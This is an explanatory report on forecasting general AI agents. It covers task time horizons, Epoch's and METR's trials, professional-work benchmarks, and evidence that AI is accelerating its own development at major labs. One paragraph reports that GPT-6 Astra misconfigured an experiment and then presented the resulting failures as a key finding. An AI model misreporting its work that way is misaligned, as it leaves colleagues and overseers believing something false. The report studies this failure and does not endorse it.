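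She thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project know many things that never get into the task list, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole project might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than any human team would. She therefore thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, though she says it isn't clear how far it will go.

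Extrapolating the trend assumes that each doubling in task length is about as hard as the last, which hasn't always been true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimates from the data how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

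There could be another flat stretch among longer tasks. If tasks longer than a few weeks are bundles, horizons could go from weeks to years quickly, and the dates in the table would be too late. But if a year-long job needs something that a week-long one does not, such as knowledge of a company built up over many months, the dates could be too early. METR's older data can't settle this because they include few very long tasks. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human timings and relied on an expert's figure, which Cotra notes was more common for the long ones.

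The length of a task also depends on who does it. The workers METR times are new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. At those ratios, Astra's time horizon of a working week would be between two and eight hours of work for an insider. The ratio probably shrinks on longer jobs, since a contractor who spends three months on a project learns how it works. But most employees are insiders, and a general agent would have to take over their ordinary tasks.

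### From long software tasks to most tasks

Even a very long horizon on METR's suite would mainly reflect ability on software tasks. METR has applied the same method to nine benchmarks in other areas, including science, robotics, computer use and driving. Horizons on these benchmarks grew at broadly similar rates, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

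If the rates are similar, other kinds of work will follow software with a lag. In an occupation where AI's horizon is 100 times shorter than in software, it is now about 24 minutes. Reaching 40 hours would take 6.6 doublings, or two years at the fast rate and nearly four at the slow one. Agents would then be doing week-long tasks in that occupation between late 2028 and mid-2030. The assumption that the rates are similar is the weak point, because METR compared them in July 2025, before most of the recent acceleration, and Epoch AI's caution about programming and mathematics applies here too.

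Real work is also messy. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length. In the original data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been METR's main result, since those tasks are the most realistic. That is a fair criticism of the level of ability METR reported, but the models improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half, so the result gave little reason to expect the trend to stop. Those models were from early 2025, but the November update still found AI weaker than people on tasks that call for judgment.

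On tasks of about GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. This limits how much an employer gains by letting an agent try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With METR's split, and even odds on the middle third, three attempts would complete only about 62.5% of the tasks, and somebody would still have to recognize the attempt that worked. The tasks that the model always fails need a person or a better model. If Astra's results divide in the same way, it can't do around a third of week-long software tasks at all.

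The strongest challenge to extending the trend comes from the labs' records of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well its coding agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on real research, compared with a working week on METR's suite.

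The difference is larger at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with those on the labs' internal tasks. For matched models, he finds that the METR-style figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September, he gets 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes.

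Naam estimates his METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and his figure of 26.7 hours looks too high. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons were the same as GPT-5's, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would be about seven hours at 80%. That is 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's own model-by-model figure. He also considers the objection that some of the labs' tasks may be impossible. This would greatly affect an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks at every length had no solution, even a perfect agent would never get above 80%. METR's suite has less of this problem because people had completed most of its tasks.

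A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so on its own it would delay the dates by a year and a half at the fast rate and by three years at the slow one. Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This record covers only four months at one company, and a change in the mix of tasks could distort it. But if the slower growth continues through 2027, METR's doubling time will be too short for ordinary work, and general agents will arrive later than any date in the table.

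## Whether agents can do ordinary work

Naam's comparison suggests that agents do much worse on a lab's own work than on tasks prepared for a test. Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Ordinary work often isn't like that. For example, a sales manager might ask for "something for the board on why renewals are down" without saying how long it should be. Two colleagues might have half the information, and nobody would know until next quarter whether the explanation was right. Forecasters disagree about how much an agent's programming skill will help it with a request like this.

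### Why training favors tasks that can be checked

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its successful attempts at a problem, so every attempt needs a score. For a programming task, the lab can score an attempt by running tests, which takes seconds, costs almost nothing and usually gives the same result each time. It can also give partial credit for passing six tests out of ten, so the model learns something even from failed attempts. Wiblin calls this *feedback density*. He says METR and many others have found it to be the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest.

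Suppose a lab wants a million scored attempts at the memo for the board. If an experienced manager needs half an hour to grade each one, the grading would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people. At $100 an hour, that would cost $50 million, which a frontier lab could afford. The quality of the grades is a bigger problem. Two managers will disagree about the same memo, and confident writing may impress both, so the model partly learns to write what graders like. The lab could wait to see whether each explanation of the renewals proved correct, but then every score would take three months.

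A second model can grade work against a written list of criteria, which makes loosely defined tasks partly checkable. The grading is only as good as the list, and much of what makes a memo good is hard to write down in advance.

Labs also have commercial reasons to concentrate on code. Programmers are expensive, so the market for coding agents is large, and better coding agents help a lab with its own research. Agents may therefore be better at coding than at other office work partly because labs have put more effort into it, and the gap could narrow if labs put as much into bookkeeping.

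Whether work can be checked only partly explains where agents succeed. Udinmwen reports that on OpenAI's internal research tasks, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. Engineers can test inference code, so a lack of feedback is probably not the main obstacle. More likely, agents struggle because the code is part of a very large system, and changing it safely requires knowing how the rest works. Many office jobs also require this kind of knowledge of a larger system.

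### Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tested agents on the work of its own employees, starting with the researcher Anson Ho. In February 2026, Ho tried to hand over his job to the best agents available. On Epoch AI's website, he proposed picking tasks that people regularly do, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise to see how fast AI improves. The agents failed every task. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

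By October Epoch had a larger version, with six models and 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders scored the results against a rubric of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

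In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, because the agents may have passed mostly the easier items. Suppose a report has 20 rubric items, of which 13 concern the data, the format and the code, and seven concern whether the argument holds. An agent that always gets the 13 right and the seven wrong scores 65% without producing a usable report. Epoch's agents showed something of this pattern, coming up with promising research directions but struggling to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

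While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careless employee might set the limit too low, but presenting the failures as a finding is worse, because a colleague who read only the write-up would believe something false.

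When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. In general, the agents did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

Epoch ran the trial again in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard for an employee, not even the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

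The standard is strict because someone still has to fix a piece of work that has one serious flaw. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output in the October round if a person had submitted it. This standard is right for judging whether an agent can replace an employee, but it is harsh for measuring usefulness, since employees' first drafts also need corrections and a draft that meets 65% of the requirements can save its reader a good deal of time.

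Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping such tasks keeps the trial difficult, but it also hides progress. If Epoch removed every task that agents mastered, agents could take over most of the organization's work and still fail every task left in the trial.

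Epoch's 11 tasks are a fair sample of what analysts, writers and designers do. They are less informative about clerical work, which takes up far more hours across the economy, because an agent that failed all of them could still maintain a customer database.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November update, which credited GPT-6 Astra with software tasks a working week long, also included tasks that require judgment. In one of them, models had to design new evaluations of AI. Designing a good evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model might get a high score without having the ability in question. No program can grade that, so METR's researchers scored the designs.

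Accounts of the result seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. But it also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if METR's bar is lower than usefulness, for example if a design can clear it and still need reworking by a researcher. The ratings show that models have improved at this kind of task within a year, but an employer would care more that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

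In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had run a similar exercise in September, testing Opus 5.5 on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Such exercises test judgment separately from writing. A model can produce fluent philosophy by imitating what it has read, but to rate an argument it has to tell a good one from a bad one that sounds just as good. A manager has to make a similar judgment when comparing two suppliers' proposals.

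METR had seen similar weaknesses in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. According to METR (2026), its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based this assessment mainly on an AI engineering contest and information from Anthropic, so it did little to test the model's judgment.

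Designing AI evaluations and grading philosophy make up a tiny share of general work, but many jobs involve deciding what matters. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, so the evidence may not get much more precise for now than a rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above".

### Tests of paid and professional work

Other tests use paid work or tasks that closely resemble it. Agents' scores on these tests range from under 5% to over 70%, mostly because the tests define success differently.

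| Test | What the agent does | Standard of comparison | Previous score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Professional standard | 2.5% (late 2025) | Under 5% (mid-2026) |
| GDPval | Single pieces of professional work | A professional's version | – | None in Astra's launch results |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks at a computer from many fields | Other models | 53.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
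| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating software, with partial credit | Other models | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The Remote Labor Index is the hardest of these benchmarks for agents. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from projects on online freelance platforms to test how far skill on simpler benchmarks carries over to larger and more varied work (Tech Brew, 2025). The human baseline is high by construction, because these are real jobs that freelancers are paid to finish. At launch, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. By mid-2026, the figure was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

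A reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues gives more detail on the launch results. The index had 240 projects in 23 fields. About 46% of the failures were finished work that wasn't good enough, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed files. Better file handling alone would therefore have left a lot of bad work.

Even if the score had reached 5%, that would be one doubling in about seven months. Four more doublings at that pace would take it to 80% in late 2028. But success at whole projects probably doesn't grow by steady doubling, because errors multiply as they did with the forty contracts. For a project of ten parts, all of which must be right, independent errors give these odds:

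| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of an acceptable project |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

An agent that gets each part of a project right 70% of the time completes very few projects, while one at 90% completes a third. Agents that score below 5% may therefore already be good at most parts of the work, and their scores could rise very quickly. Scores could also stay low for years if agents nearly always fail at one part, such as judging whether a design looks right.

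GDPval is easier for agents because each task requires only one document or file and comes with the background material. Professionals compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reports that its best model had matched or beaten the expert in most comparisons by the end of 2025. An agent can therefore produce a good report from a complete brief long before it can be trusted with a whole project.

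OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate software, which is part of nearly all office work but rarely a whole job. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed 34.3% of the credit, and Astra missed 27.4%, about a fifth less. If each new model cut the missed share by another fifth, it would take eight more models to bring it below 5%. On Agents' Last Exam, the missed share fell by only an eighth. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though labs now release new ones every few months or faster.

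GDPval and Agents' Last Exam cover the widest range of occupations, which has drawn criticism. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations. They argue that many tasks can't justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and it deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but it is the wrong choice for deciding whether an agent is general because it leaves out the ordinary work that makes up most of what people do.

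Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a similar test called APEX-Agents. They expect scores to rise along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so an agent could master them and still be unable to do any digital profession from end to end. An accountant, for example, also has to find out which reports are needed and chase the people who have the figures.

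### Agents in charge of a business

A few experiments have put agents in charge of projects that last for weeks. Wiblin lists simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose agents organize live events, and a real cafe and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He calls these experiments odd, but also the best attempts so far to measure the gap between agents' performance on clean tasks and on messy ones.

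The startup Andon Labs had a version of Claude manage human workers at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to a Time magazine report retold in Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), Claude fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but was slow to do so because the employee handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory. A human manager could easily have been as slow, out of kindness or to avoid a scene, but probably wouldn't have forgotten that the shop had rules about lateness.

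This was one incident with one model, and software that always kept the handbook in the model's context might have prevented it. Still, a 40-minute test can't reveal this kind of failure. Each decision a shop manager makes is easy, but the hard part is remembering what happened three weeks ago and seeing that it matters today.

Planning a business seems to be much easier for agents than running one. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes telling Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The agent screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. Then it read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan. Mollick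 would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester.

He stopped the experiment before the service launched because he worried that it would charge customers for something poor, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run it. He suspects that with a few hours of human work a week he could make a real attempt at the business, which would still save a remarkable amount of labor.

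Mollick noticed a subtler weakness when he asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He says he can't always tell whether this is a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

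Nobody publishes a regular score for experiments like these, so it is hard to say how fast agents are improving at them. Planned Obsolescence offers one of the few comparisons with an earlier forecast, finding that event planning was roughly on track while mathematics was well ahead. Only a small share of jobs involve running a shop or an event, but far more, including most office jobs, require keeping something going with other people over several weeks.

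### A lag or a missing ability

One interpretation is that agents are just behind on messy work and will catch up a year or two after they master coding. METR's judgment ratings rose within a year, and Epoch has already handed over one task. Computer use is a precedent. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models saw the screen poorly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that is a lag of 19 to 24 months. Astra now finds things on a screen with over 90% accuracy, so at least the perception problem is largely gone.

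People who take this view can also point to the arithmetic of the ten-part project. If agents fail at whole jobs mainly because small errors accumulate, more of the current kind of training will keep reducing those errors, and jobs will become automatable in quick succession. Something like this happened with coding agents in late 2025, when they became useful without any visible progress on the abilities they supposedly lacked.

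The opposing view is that the remaining failures all happen because agents don't sense when something is wrong, and that more practice on checkable tasks won't fix this. Astra mistook its own setup error for a discovery, Fable didn't see that its course was dull, and Claude lost track of a handbook. Each agent could probably have fixed the problem if somebody had mentioned it. People mostly learn to notice such problems by doing a job for a long time and seeing how things turn out. If this view is right, agents may need a way to learn on the job that changes how they work after months of experience.

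The Remote Labor Index gives this view some support, since its score at most doubled while time horizons on software tasks grew severalfold. METR also notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success rate on them, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Something other than length must be making those jobs hard for AI, and longer horizons won't necessarily overcome it.

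Estimates of how soon agents will catch up on vague work also tend to be too optimistic when they start from benchmark trends. Labs improve fastest at whatever they can measure, and forecasters can extrapolate only what somebody has measured. The same applies to the 19 to 24 months for computer use, which is easy to test.

A lag seems the better explanation for work with a definite product, such as a reconciled account, a formatted contract or a chart. Graders can score these, agents already do some of them well, and a year or two is a reasonable guess for the rest. The case for a new method is stronger for jobs where an employee's value comes from knowing the firm, its customers and last year's mistakes. Notes may be an adequate substitute for that knowledge, but nobody has run an agent in such a job long enough to find out. A general agent has to do most tasks, not every job, so it could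 arrive before anyone knows whether notes are enough.

### A result that would show a general agent

The most convincing test would resemble a probation period. Researchers would draw a random sample of jobs done mainly at a computer, weighted by hours worked, so that payroll clerks appeared much more often than chip designers. They would place an agent in each job for three months, with the accounts, colleagues and vague instructions that a new employee gets, and place newly hired people in similar jobs for comparison. The managers who normally judge the work would accept or reject it, where possible without knowing whether an agent or a person did it.

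The researchers would also have to subtract the time people spent checking the agent's work. If an agent does 30 hours of a clerk's 40-hour week but someone spends 12 hours reviewing the results, the net saving is 18 hours, or 45% of the week. The agent would then have done three quarters of the work without replacing most of the job.

An agent would pass if, after that subtraction, it replaced more than half of all the sampled hours, with a rejection rate no higher than the new employees' and at a lower cost. In a cheaper version, 50 ordinary employers would repeat Epoch's trial on their own routine work and continue to count tasks after agents master them. If agents met the employee standard on tasks that make up most of the hours at most of those employers, it would be hard to deny that general agents had arrived.

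## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Agents that can't yet hold an office job may still be good enough at programming and running experiments to help build their successors. If they are, general agents will arrive sooner than present trends suggest. Few other disagreements about timing change the expected date as much. Suppose general agents were five years away at the 2024 pace of progress. At twice that pace they would be two and a half years away, and if the pace then kept doubling every year, about 17 months.

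### The loop and its limits

To improve a model, researchers think of a change to the training method, write the code for it, and run an experiment to see if it helps. The lab includes successful changes in its next big training run, and its staff use the resulting model to look for more.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

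Claude is weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These choices were easy to beat because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, but the rate still rose 13 percentage points in five months.

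Experiments also need chips and time. A training run that must process a fixed amount of data on a fixed number of chips takes just as long however good the staff are. METR's Joel Becker thinks physical limits such as power may stay manageable through 2030 but money could run out sooner, according to AI Engineer's account of his talk.

These limits hold research back well before coding is fully automated. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 spent writing code, 30 deciding what to try and interpreting results, and 40 waiting for experiments. Doubling the speed of coding saves 15 days, which makes the project only 1.18 times as fast. Doubling the speed of all the human work makes it 1.43 times as fast. If the human work took no time at all, the project would still take 40 days.

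A lab can partly get around this by choosing its experiments better. Greenblatt's model accounts for that by treating progress in methods as proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Better methods account for only part of overall progress, because labs also train with more computing power each year. The table assumes that these two sources originally contributed half each, and that only labor speeds up.

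| Speed of researchers' work | Progress in methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 3.5x | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| 7.4x | 3.0x | 2.0x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.5x |

The second row matches a guess in a July note from METR (2026) that AI research and development would double in speed when researchers were about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra thinks doubling *overall* progress takes an even larger speedup than the third row implies. Cotra starts from a range of 4 to 9 times and raises it to perhaps 10, because a lab that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster.

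### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The METR assessment that led the AI Futures Project to revise its dates in November is the most detailed outside evidence on whether this loop is already running. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and AI use. The team did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

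On 5 November, METR published an estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most but not all of the team agreed with the estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise.

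Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. Including unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend. He adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

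METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Researchers described "signs of life" in AI's ability to contribute to the most important parts of training by itself, but it could not yet make highly significant contributions.

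Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the material could help other developers go faster. But because of the redactions, readers must take almost entirely on trust METR's finding that nothing obvious will prevent further acceleration over the next year.

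Anthropic's account has also moved toward METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

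### Other explanations for the acceleration

OpenAI had a similar burst of progress earlier, and nobody attributed that one to AI agents. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both labs may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic a year behind. If so, progress would continue at the new rate but wouldn't keep speeding up.

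This explanation fits the timing well, and METR suspects that other factors contributed in late 2025. But it doesn't rule out that AI is now sustaining the pace, as METR thinks it is. Anthropic redacted the evidence that would help outsiders decide.

Some of the rise may also be a jump caused by a change in model size. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. A forecast should extrapolate the growth but not the jump. Five years of progress at the old rate would take about three years at 1.63 times that rate, and 2.6 years at 1.9 times.

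Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes AI's share of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but his concern is the chips used for experiments. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers twice as productive, the company has a strong incentive to double the number of chips they experiment on. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and chips doubles progress in methods, while doubling labor alone multiplies it by only 1.46, so AI by itself would account for less than half of the gain. Even if AI caused the company to buy the chips, the speedup would still need them, which matters for a forecast because the loop would slow down whenever chips ran short.

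Regular figures on how labs use their chips would help settle whether AI is speeding up its own development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing some such figures, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well people oversee it.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI development. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

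The steady index is the best evidence here against a general acceleration, because it measures the outcome. The 88% figure is weaker evidence, since an engineer who spends five minutes steering an agent may still have saved a day of work. Outsiders can't inspect the index either, and an index made of benchmarks can miss an acceleration once models score near the maximum.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His statement and the October finding may cover different months, and a lab can release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with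 measurements, but it may already be out of date.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November OpenAI published a measure that does show a sharp break. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

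The recent period looks better in this comparison because progress in the earlier one was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The speedup coincides with a model known as Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.047 a year over the whole four years, and the recent rate is about three times that. Catching up could explain much of the speedup even if AI didn't contribute to it.

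Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape partly results from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledges its sample of code is small.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's models therefore improved a great deal while their loss was flat, so a sevenfold change in how fast loss changes doesn't mean a sevenfold change in the rate of progress. The broader capability indexes show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning.

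OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining is improving quickly again, but it gives little evidence of why. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027.

### Measuring the help that programmers get

Studies of how AI affects coding speed measure the first step of a possible feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Their results range from a slowdown to a speedup of about 13 times, and each method is biased toward either overestimating or underestimating the effect.

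METR's 2025 experiment, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, has the best design. Experienced developers took longer with AI, as AI Engineer recounts, but the tools they used are now old. METR's later study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but developers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part because they would have had to do some of their work without it. That reluctance makes such studies harder to run as AI improves.

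In February METR (2026) tried a cheaper method on 5,305 Claude transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the person spent. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. These figures apply only to tasks that people chose to give to Claude. If those tasks would have filled 40% of someone's week and she now does them five times as fast, she finishes the whole week's work only about 1.5 times as fast.

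Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubts the figure altogether if it means that AI is worth as much as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

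By October, the staff's average estimate of the speedup from the best internal model was 12 times. They gave their estimates by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Still, it fits METR's main finding better than it first appears to, because in the table above a twelvefold speedup of researchers makes overall progress only about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range. The true speedup of researchers could be well under 12 times and still double the pace of overall progress.

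The amount of code produced is the least useful measure of how much AI speeds up development. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this overstates the productivity gain. METR suggests in a July note that AI code may be wordier, and that AI may speed people up most on programs nobody would otherwise have written. Twenty small programs, each 5% as valuable as an ordinary one, are together only as valuable as one ordinary program. For this reason, METR (2026) asked people separately in a May survey how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become.

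### Whether pauses change the date

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

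About 95% of the six-week delay disappears. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and any better method its staff find in December can go into the January run. Other labs haven't stopped either. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that a halt by one company would only change who leads.

Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This slows the loop more directly, but still only slightly. If a new model would raise the pace of research from 2 to 2.2 times the historical rate, using the old model for 14 more days would lose 2.8 days of progress at the historical rate, or a little over one day at the new rate.

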